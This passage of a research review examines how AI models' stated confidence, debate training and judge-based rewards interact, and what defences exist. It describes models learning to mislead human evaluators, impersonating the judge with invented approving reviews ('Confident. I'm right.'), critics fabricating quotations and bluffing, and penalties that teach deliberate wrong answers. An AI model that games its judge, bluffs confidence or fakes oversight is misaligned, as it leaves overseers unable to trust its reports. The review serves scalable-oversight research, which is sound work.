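In the game, a high report leads the user to delegate, which reveals whether the agent was right. In some oversight systems, such as Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, high confidence has the opposite effect, because only low-confidence answers go to a person. If such a system relied on stated confidence, a model that sounded certain would win approval and also avoid the check that could reveal a mistake. This is an inference from the two designs, and neither group of researchers tested it.

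The user in the Confidence Game was a formula that updated its beliefs perfectly. Human judges who get no feedback are probably more like the trusting user, since Jones and colleagues found that an adviser's errors didn't make it less persuasive to such judges. But the game's user can't inspect the work before deciding and has no opponent to quote clause 31, while an overseer may have both kinds of help. If an opponent exposed a bluff before the verdict, the model might lose the case instead of a little reputation later.

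The bluffing rates come from a single model that was more than a year old when the paper appeared, so they are weak evidence of how often current models would bluff. The argument that honest reporting unravels isn't specific to that model, but it holds only if the agent pursues its payoff.

Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* that designers should treat AI-assisted decisions as a repeated game, in which the AI's expressed uncertainty shapes when people accept its output and when they verify it. They use "strategic" to describe this effect on people's habits, and the term doesn't imply that the AI misreports anything.

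In Arghal and colleagues' pilot study of 180 people, participants received feedback on each item and a score for their own decisions. They verified more, and their blind acceptance of wrong recommendations reportedly fell by about half. Weak judges usually don't get feedback on every item, so this design may not be available where oversight is hardest. The AI in the pilot followed a fixed rule for expressing uncertainty and couldn't adapt to more careful users. The model in the Confidence Game could adapt, but it wasn't tested with real people.

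## What do models learn when they are trained to convince a weaker judge?

In the Confidence Game, the prompt described what the model would gain if it was believed. Training can reward a model for being believed without such a prompt, because the training algorithm reinforces whichever answers the judge accepts. If the judge never changes, a trick that works on it once will probably keep working.

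The table compares two hypothetical styles of answer. The judge is fairly good at checking careful answers, but it accepts 85% of forceful ones whether or not they are right.

| | Careful, plain answers | Forceful answers that skip steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 85% |
| Average reward | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Correlation between verdicts and truth | 0.48 | 0 |

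The forceful style gets a higher reward, so training makes the model use it more. Accuracy falls by ten points while the reward rises, and a developer who could see only the reward would think the model was improving. This is judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors rather than by being right.

Researchers can detect judge hacking by comparing the judge's verdicts with an answer key. They need the key to see whether the reward is rising while accuracy falls, or whether the verdicts are becoming a less reliable guide to the truth.

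### When people were the judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human evaluators. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They based the reward on stand-ins for human judgment, because asking people during training would have cost too much. Then 45 people judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

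| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall, correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved.

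Training made the models' wrong answers harder to fault. Before training, a model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. On the passage questions, people became more likely to accept wrong answers with 100% confidence.

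Wen and colleagues then tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the incorrect programs from this experiment. A search for deliberate deception can evidently miss a model that has only learned what evaluators accept.

However, later work casts doubt on the cause of these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. People did accept more of these models' errors after training, but ordinary RLHF may not have the same effect.

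### Training with and without a critic

The clearest evidence on AI judges comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

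In solo training, the judge read only the model's solution. In debate training, the same model also learned to play a critic, and the two roles split the judge's eight votes on each problem. The judge decided only whether the final answer was right. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in a third version of the training, where it was also the reward.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
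|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, solo | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge's votes, with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to the peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate improved on solo training by 2.1 points and the answer key improved on it by 4.7, so debate achieved about 45% of the answer key's gain. The gain from debate is small and statistically less certain than it appears. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates the amount of evidence. The comparison also rests on three solo runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key.

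The drop in accuracy after solo training's peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key would see the reward still rising and keep training. With an answer key, the developer could stop at 72.6%, only two points below debate. The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer under debate.

The critic may not be the only cause of this. To keep debate training stable, the researchers made each model update a quarter of the size, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. Debate therefore took longer to reach its peak, and these changes could explain some of the delay in hacking. They explain the higher peak less well, though smaller updates can sometimes raise the peak too.

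### What won votes in solo training

Late in solo training, the model wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. It also impersonated the judge or the absent critic, adding comments to its own solution as if one of them had already approved it. About 90% of solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

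One case that Kenton and colleagues label as overconfidence shows several of these habits. During the day, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a pile in that order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

The model assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and that the secretary would type it first. Each of letters 1 to 7 could then be typed already or still waiting, which gave 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or might type some of the other letters before it arrives. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be typed already, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all 128 combinations gives 704.

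The model followed its wrong answer, 128, with invented reviews in which the critic and judge found no errors. It also wrote, "Confident. I'm right." The judge accepted the solution, but not necessarily because of the overconfidence. The judge's own review repeated the false assumption about letter 9, so it might have accepted 128 even without the confident ending.

Tricks like these seem to transfer easily from one problem to another. A model that learns from an answer key does noticeably better on its training problems than on new ones, but Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller gap when the reward came from a judge. Their explanation is that mathematical skills are often specific to a type of question, while a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question. If so, confident wording should transfer particularly well wherever it works, because "I am certain" fits any answer,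 though the experiment didn't test this directly.

Variants that seemed to make the judge's task easier didn't help. In one, the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, in the hope that a correct solution would expose a wrong one, but the model learned to hack this judge even faster. In another, the model had to break its solution into short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

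### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the model stopped impersonating the judge in its solutions, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims, and these objections convinced the judge. In one debate, the model had minimized an expression using a value that the variables could never reach. The critic identified this error within its 100-word limit, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

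The critic also learned less useful habits. It raised trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems, and it almost stopped confirming that correct solutions were correct, even when instructed to. This happened because it earned votes only when the judge ruled against the solution. Asking a critic to be honest about its confidence may fail for the same reason if training rewards it for winning.

Rewards could also override an instruction to give wrong answers. The model followed the instruction at first, but learned during training to ignore it and solve the problems. Its peak accuracy was close to that of the ordinary version. The reward favoured right answers in this case because they were the easier way to convince the judge.

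The length of the critic's replies made a large difference. In early experiments without a word limit, the replies grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in their commentary on the results that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Training was stable with limits of up to 150 words, although at 150 the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. The commentary describes capital letters and talk of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

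### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The bluffing was worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reviews to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the model had misread the problem, often in bold or capitals. The judge was easily swayed, despite instructions to ignore persuasive language.

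The researchers also let the model reply to the critic before the weakened judge ruled. The judge's verdicts became more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the full-strength judge. In one debate, the critic urged the judge to examine a derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The model replied that the derivative was standard and explained why its sign mattered, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

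When the model could reply, it too began to use bold text, capitals and accusations against the critic. Yet the judge's short reviews focused more on the mathematics than they had without a reply. This may be because the emphasis on the two sides partly cancelled out, as equal certainty did in tests on untrained answers, or because the reply gave the judge a specific claim to check. The extra turn brought no advantage with the full-strength judge.

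A critic that knows the right answer may still fail to convince a judge of it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the answer key. When they rewarded it for correctly saying whether solutions were right, it learned to do so fairly well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to sway.

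### Why another team reads debate differently

A second team ran similar experiments at about the same time and reported more worrying behaviour. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, as the judge. With this judge, accuracy rose more in debate training than in solo training, but less than in training with an answer key.

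The judge, however, became much worse at judging solutions. The critic learned to condemn almost every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In debates with a second round, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the model could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, but more slowly.

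The solutions can improve while the judge gets worse, because the algorithm reinforces whichever solutions do better than the others. Suppose the critic's attacks cut the judge's acceptance of right solutions from 80% to 10%, and of wrong ones from 30% to 2%. The judge's individual verdicts are now nearly useless, since it rejects nine out of ten right solutions. But it is still five times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one, so the model can keep learning mathematics from its verdicts.

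The two teams draw different lessons partly because their solo-training baselines behaved differently. At Google DeepMind, solo training ended in judge hacking, so debate looked like a remedy. In the second team's runs, accuracy kept rising in solo training too, and the most visible hacking came from the critic. Elasky and colleagues found that debate's advantage also depended on the baseline when no training was involved. In one set of tests, debate scores stayed within 1.4 points across two judges and two prompts, while consultancy scores varied with both the judge and the prompt. Much of debate's apparent advantage in those tests came from consultancy's poor scores.

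Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the tasks, noting that the second team's model could already solve most of its problems and was nearly as good at judging. They think this is why the team limited how long the model could reason. Their own model had more mathematics left to learn, so improving its solutions may have earned more reward than improving its rhetoric. They also gave their critics a tight word limit. Their early results without this limit resembled the second team's but were worse, because accuracy also collapsed. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

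The teams also differ in how much a dishonest critic worries them. Kenton and colleagues write in their commentary that, after training, they would keep only the model's first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a motivated defence lawyer, whose false arguments are acceptable as long as the process produces good first answers. The second team attributed the spurious attacks to a flaw in the debate rules, which give the critic the last word and no incentive to be honest.

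Discarding the critic makes sense if developers want only better solutions, but not in AI-assisted review, where the critic's report is the product. A critic trained this way would tell the bank officer that almost any memo contained a fatal error, so the warning would mean very little. In Google DeepMind's version, one model learned both roles, so some of the critic's emphatic style could appear in the model's other work even after the critic's text is discarded, though neither team tested this.

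### Selecting persuasive answers instead of training them

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, tried a cheaper substitute for training called best-of-n. A model writes n answers, a judge scores each one, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring answer. As n rises, the chosen answers become better at convincing the judge, much as they would during training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, for a total of over 52,000 texts. The judge was a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B.

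Without a critic, the results depended on the task. On visual puzzles, choosing the judge's favourite from a larger pool raised accuracy by about 20 points. On programming questions, it made solutions more likely to win but less likely to be right. The same selection can find better answers or merely more persuasive ones, and the judge's scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Adding a critic raised accuracy on the programming questions and reversed the harm from selection. Using the most damaging critiques rather than ordinary ones made almost no difference on average. Letting the model reply helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

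This seems to conflict with early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that didn't learn alongside the model was no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. The difference may arise because a model in training has thousands of chances to find arguments that a fixed critic can't answer, while a choice among 10 or 20 solutions offers far fewer. Arcadia Alignment also tested only 28 questions in its main experiment, too few to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critiques.

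One of its examples shows how a confident tone and a false claim can work together. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. An ordinary critique tested the formula on a network with a centre and two branches, each one step long. It calculated 6 and conceded that this matched the formula, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The most damaging critique tested the same network, calculated 4, and declared that this "definitively breaks the formula", and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

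Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but both calculations are wrong. The first step reaches one end, and the second returns to the centre. From there, each attempt has an even chance of reaching the other end, and a failed attempt takes two steps. On average there is one failure before the final step, so the total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5. The formula is wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but for a false reason. The winning critique differed from the other in both arithmetic and certainty, so the example can't show which of them persuaded the judge. The judge also had to answer in a single word, with no room to check the sum.

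### How much did stated certainty contribute?

None of these experiments can answer this question, because forceful assertion always appeared alongside something else. Wen and colleagues' models invented better evidence. Google DeepMind's model impersonated the judge in solo training, and its critics fabricated quotations and, before the word limit, wrote at great length. The second team's critic made spurious objections and had the last word. Arcadia Alignment gave all its critics the same instruction never to hedge or concede.

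The order in which habits appeared doesn't show whether confident phrases persuaded the judge either. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole answer, not the specific phrase that persuaded the judge. Suppose a model writes "I am certain" mostly in solutions where it also impersonates the judge, and the impersonation alone is persuasive. Training would make both habits more common. A steady rise in confident phrases would therefore be weak evidence that they persuaded the judge.

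The researchers also didn't ask the models for a confidence figure at different stages of training, so it is unclear whether any overconfidence was trained in or strategic. The models' calibration may have got worse as the hacking increased, or a model that wrote "I'm right" might have given the same answer a low probability if asked when nothing depended on it.

In the marker tests on untrained answers, AI judges often preferred plain wording to emphatic wording, which suggests caution about blaming certainty alone. But researchers inserted those phrases, while a model in training can try thousands of wordings and keep the ones that work on its particular judge, so confident language could be more effective after training than before.

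Researchers could directly test whether stated certainty helps a model win votes for wrong answers, using mostly material from finished training runs. They could take solutions from several stages of training, replace only the claims of certainty with neutral wording, and give both versions to the same judge. They could then restore those claims and remove only the impersonation. If the first edit greatly reduced votes for wrong answers, stated certainty would be part of the hack. If only the second edit did, stated certainty would have contributed little.

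## Which defences work, and what does each cost?

A developer can reward a model for accurate confidence reports, hide those reports from the judge, or measure confidence without asking the model. Debate rules can also let an opponent challenge a claim or its stated confidence. How well these defences work depends largely on whether the model misjudges its own accuracy or has an incentive to misreport it.

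### Paying for accurate reports

A scoring rule grades a model on its stated confidence and whether its answer was right. The rule is proper if the model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. The Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is proper.

Suppose the consultant in the warehouse case believes its answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 0.6, its penalty is 0.16 when right and 0.36 when wrong, or 0.24 on average. If it reports 0.9, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.33 on average. Exaggerating its confidence by 0.3 therefore raises its average penalty by 0.09, the square of the exaggeration.

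If only the score matters, the model does best by reporting its true confidence. But if its true confidence is 0.6 and the bank officer accepts a report of 0.9 but not one of 0.6, the model gains by exaggerating whenever acceptance is worth more than the 0.09 it loses in expected score. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected score by only 0.01.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes a remedy for advisers with a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or hire a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so gains by predicting rain. The mayor can restore honesty by adding a payment that cancels this gain. Similarly, if a model gains 0.20 whenever the judge accepts, the overseer can deduct 0.20 from its score each time.

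This works only if the overseer knows the size of the stake. If acceptance is really worth 0.21, the remaining 0.01 lets the model profitably exaggerate by up to ten points. If it is worth 0.30, the limit rises to 32 points. Boutilier derives general limits on misreporting when the decision-maker knows the stake only approximately.

A heavier penalty can teach a model to fail on purpose, though it looks like a simpler defence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that give one point for a right answer and subtract a multiple of the Brier penalty. If the penalty is doubled, a model that has a 40% chance of being right and reports it honestly has an expected score of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24, or −0.08. It can score exactly 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. With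 the ordinary penalty, its expected score for an honest attempt is 0.16, so it does better by trying.

Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with several of these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions about supplied documents, some with relevant passages missing, and on the easiest problems in a mathematics set.

| Reward | Documents, easy | Documents, medium | Documents, hard | Mathematics, easy |
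|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Right answers and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Right answers and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty did no visible harm on a second mathematics set, so the problem doesn't always appear. Where it did appear, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 on questions it could often have answered. An overseer might welcome that response if the model could not have answered.

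The danger comes from the ratio between the penalty and the reward for right answers, so a developer can raise both in proportion until they outweigh any reward for approval in training. This doesn't protect against a gain the developer doesn't know about, and it doesn't help in deployment, when nobody is scoring the reports.

### What calibration training has achieved

Training against a scoring rule has greatly improved calibration in small models. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the logarithmic rule, which penalises a wrong answer stated at 99% confidence twice as much as one stated at 90%. The Brier score penalises it only about a fifth more. The model gave each answer first, and the training changed only the confidence it stated afterwards, so the model had no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

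Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers and confidence together, using the ordinary Brier penalty. The table compares their model with one they trained only to give right answers. It compares Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model with the same model before calibration training.

| Test | Calibration error without the reward | With the reward | AUC without | AUC with |
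|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni: trivia (training task) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Bani-Harouni: medical questions | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni: common-sense questions | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Damani: document questions (training task) | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Damani: average of six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Neither method reduced accuracy much, and AUC rose in every comparison. Prompting is a poor substitute for the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only to give right answers to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

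The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar questions, where the calibration error of 0.21 is still large. Overseers need the most help with unfamiliar work. Damani and colleagues also found that their model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. All these models are small, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect similar results on larger ones but haven't tested them.

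Training can also fail to teach a model to use the whole confidence scale. Wang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning adjusts only the confidence values that the model tries, so if it never reports less than 90%, training cannot reward a lower report. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after calibration training, models answering coding questions mostly reported a few confidence values, and gave the same ones for right and wrong answers.

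An overseer who can't retrain a model can still give it feedback. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model states its confidence on practice questions, receives scores under a proper scoring rule, and then gets a summary of its past errors with each new question. Across four models and three tests, this lowered the average calibration error by 58%. The summary can correct a mistaken estimate, but it doesn't give a model that benefits from having its answers accepted any reason to report the corrected estimate.

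A judge reads confidence from tone and detail as well as from a stated number. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on how a listener would react to the whole response. A second model acted as the listener, reading each response with the answer hidden and deciding whether to accept it. The training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected, and treated an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome.

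Five people then judged answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to trivia questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from the model before the training and 17 of 41 after it. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37. This is direct evidence that better-placed confidence can protect people from accepting wrong answers, but the test was small, with five judges and about 80 questions.

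The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and sounded more authoritative when it was right. It ended one answer about the date of the attack on Pearl Harbor with "Duh." The method relies on an answer key to tie the model's tone to whether it is right. If the training had rewarded every accepted answer, right or wrong, the same set-up would have taught the model to persuade.

### When nobody knows the right answer

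All of these methods need known answers. If answers can be checked but checking takes effort, an overseer can check a random sample and raise the penalties to compensate. With one answer in ten checked, a tenfold penalty keeps the expected penalty for the 0.9 bluff at 0.09. The sample must be random, because confident answers that are exempt from checking also escape the penalty.

When nobody can check a model's answers, some training methods use those answers as a stand-in for the truth. *SpeCal* (2026) describes a common version, in which the model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. Scoring confidence against the majority answer would be circular. If 14 of 16 answers say that the borrower may sell the warehouse, "yes" counts as right, and the scoring rule rewards the model for being sure of it.

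The method in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) buys true answers for some questions, uses the model's majority answer where a classifier predicts that it is reliable, and drops the rest. But the classifier relies partly on how much the model's answers agree with each other, so it might accept a wrong answer if the model consistently makes the same mistake.

Peer prediction needs no answer key because it compares models with each other. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have several models answer a question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely model A's answer is before and after reading model B's. Model B's score depends on how much its answer improves the estimate. For example, if the estimate rises from 20% to 60%, model B's score is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that truthful and informative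 answers are more useful than evasive ones for predicting what other models will say.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no model gains by being the only one to lie. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it on pairs of answers that peer prediction had ranked. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

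The method scores only answers, so it would need to be extended to cover stated confidence. Its proofs also don't cover collusion. The method encourages models to say what they believe, but it doesn't directly reward them for being right. If several copies of one model all overlook clause 31, they will still predict each other's answers very well.

### Keeping the statement from the judge

An overseer can also withhold confidence statements from the judge. This works the same way whether training inflated the statement or the model inflated it for gain. There is some support for going further and showing the judge only evidence. When Jain and colleagues first compared what people saw, this was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy.

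Hiding a model's confidence statements does more harm the more informative they are. Hiding the hypothetical Model B's statements would deprive an overseer of a valuable guide to which answers to check, but nothing would be lost by hiding Model C's, which never vary. Telling the two models apart requires questions with known answers.

Deleting phrases such as "I am certain" and "probably" leaves plain assertions, which judges read as confident. In the warehouse debate this would help, because the dishonest side would lose its emphasis and the honest side would lose its hedge. But if the hedge had been on the wrong answer, deleting it would remove a useful warning. A filter for these phrases would also miss invented citations, extra length and other ways of seeming reliable.

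Replacing a model's confidence phrases may be better than deleting them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* rewrites the answer so that its wording matches a calibrated confidence figure obtained from outside the text. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used to develop the method. The judge keeps a useful signal and the model no longer controls the wording, but the new wording is only as accurate as the confidence figure.

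Showing the judge only evidence still lets the model choose which evidence to show. A consultant that can't say "95% sure" can still quote clause 14 of the agreement and leave out clause 31. To learn about clause 31, the judge would have to search the agreement separately or hear from an opponent.

### Measuring confidence instead of asking for it

An overseer can compute a model's confidence instead of asking the model to state it. In the trivia test by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, agreement among the untrained model's repeated answers had a calibration error of 0.11 and an AUC of 0.82, far better than the model's own statements (0.35 and 0.59). After calibration training, however, the statements were better than the agreement measure. They also required much less computation, because the model had to answer only once.

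Other computed measures are less dependable. Damani and colleagues tested the probability that their model gave to the words of its final answer. The calibration error was 0.36, because the model's reasoning usually already contained an answer, and the model then gave those words a probability near 1 when it wrote them. The measure still ranked answers well on document questions, with an AUC of 0.72, but its AUC on mathematics was 0.52, close to guessing.

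A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model's answer is right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained one that was well calibrated on trivia, with a calibration error of 0.02, but had an error of 0.48 on common-sense questions. Like calibration training, a probe needs training questions with known answers and may not work on other subjects.

Training can shift computed confidence too. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains agreement to track correctness by rewarding right answers for agreeing in meaning with the model's other attempts, and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. But a different reward can make agreement track something other than correctness. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question say "yes" and the correct answer is "no". A reward for matching the majority pushes the model towards "yes" every time,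 which raises its computed confidence to 100% and removes the right answers it used to give.

A model that gains from approval could raise the measure in the same way, by repeating one wrong answer. This is harder than adding "I am certain", because the model can't coordinate separate attempts, but a habit that produces the same answer in each attempt would be enough. A sensible precaution is to use computed confidence to decide which answers need checking and to keep it out of the reward. Even then, training that rewards only right answers can push agreement too high, so the overseer still has to recalibrate the measure.

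### Letting an opponent contest it

An opponent can quote clause 31 to show that the claim is wrong, even though it can't inspect the consultant's belief. A model that expects this reply may have less to gain from bluffing.

The opponent may also bluff. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a length limit kept the critic from overwhelming the judge, and a chance to reply helped when the judge was weak. But a strict limit can leave too little space to explain a subtle error, and an extra turn allows more emphatic language.

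Using several judges helps only if different things mislead them. If a confident phrase misleads each of three judges 30% of the time, and they err independently, it misleads a majority 22% of the time. If the phrase always works on either all three or none of them, adding judges changes nothing. Copies of the same model are likely to share weaknesses, so a panel of different models is probably safer than repeated votes from one.

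### Making probabilities part of the debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds stated probabilities into the rules of debate. This is meant to handle cases where a debater splits a false claim into smaller claims and nobody can find the false one.

Suppose a dishonest debater says that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows both sides that it isn't, but neither can find its factors. The debater divides the possible values of the smallest factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't in it. Nine of these claims are true, and an opponent who has to identify the false one can only guess.

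In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the error. It acts as an estimator and states probabilities, while the prover tries to show that they are wrong:

1. The prover answers yes or no to the original question, and the estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
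3. The estimator states how likely the smaller claims are to be true, separately and together. These figures imply a new probability for the larger claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference on average and the estimator loses it. If it differs in the other direction, the estimator gains.
5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the two sides repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
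6. In the last round, a person judges a claim that is small enough to check, and the verdict takes the place of the new probability.

The prover also earns a small reward at the start if its answer fits the estimator's probability. The stakes then rise each round, so that a late correction by the human judge outweighs what either side gained earlier.

In the prime number example, the estimator can consistently rate the number as almost certainly not prime and give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, because exactly one range contains the smallest factor. If the prover picks a range at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average, it gains nothing by hiding an error it can't find itself.

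The rules also penalise the estimator for unjustified confidence, whereas a consultant can claim to be "95% sure" without that risk. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 95% chance of being true, then gives the smaller claims probabilities that imply only 70% for the original claim. A prover who said that 95% was too high gains 0.25 times the stake for that round, and the estimator loses the same amount.

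The estimator's best strategy is to state probabilities whose errors the prover can't predict, which is easier than knowing the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this with about as much computation as the prover uses, as long as the prover splits each claim into only a few smaller ones. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims.

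The protocol can reliably reward a correct answer only if the prover can find a stable argument for it, meaning one that small errors in its smaller claims can't easily overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express stability as a number, ρ (rho). If each smaller claim has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 2ρ% chance of being wrong.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support the drug would be false only if at least a quarter of the favourable ones were wrong. This gives a ρ of 4, so a 2% doubt about each study creates at most an 8% doubt about the conclusion, however many studies there are.

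The warehouse case shows how stability can favour one answer over another. The argument that the borrower may not sell needs only two claims, that clause 31 covers collateral and that the warehouse is collateral, so its ρ is 2. The argument that the borrower may sell has to show that nothing in the agreement restricts the sale. If the prover divides the agreement into ten parts, a 2% doubt about each could add up to 20%. The estimator could exploit this by expressing a little doubt about every part, even if the agreement permitted the sale.

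The protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument that is unstable. However, some correct but delicate arguments also lose, such as mathematical proofs, in which every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit such proofs to a computer proof checker.

Instability also slows training. The number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Five rounds would need about 32 debates if ρ is 2, and about 100,000 if ρ is 10.

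An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. The July 2026 version corrects this, so readers should rely on that one.

### What happened when researchers trained it

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first full attempt to train language models on this protocol. The experiments used questions about long passages, with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

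The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout training without steady improvement, and its accuracy in the main experiment stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims were barely related to the larger ones, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The second outcome is better supported by the results, because the prover hardly changed and so hadn't learned to exploit anything. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory and how models learn, but they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts as likely contributors. The experiment didn't separate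 these explanations.

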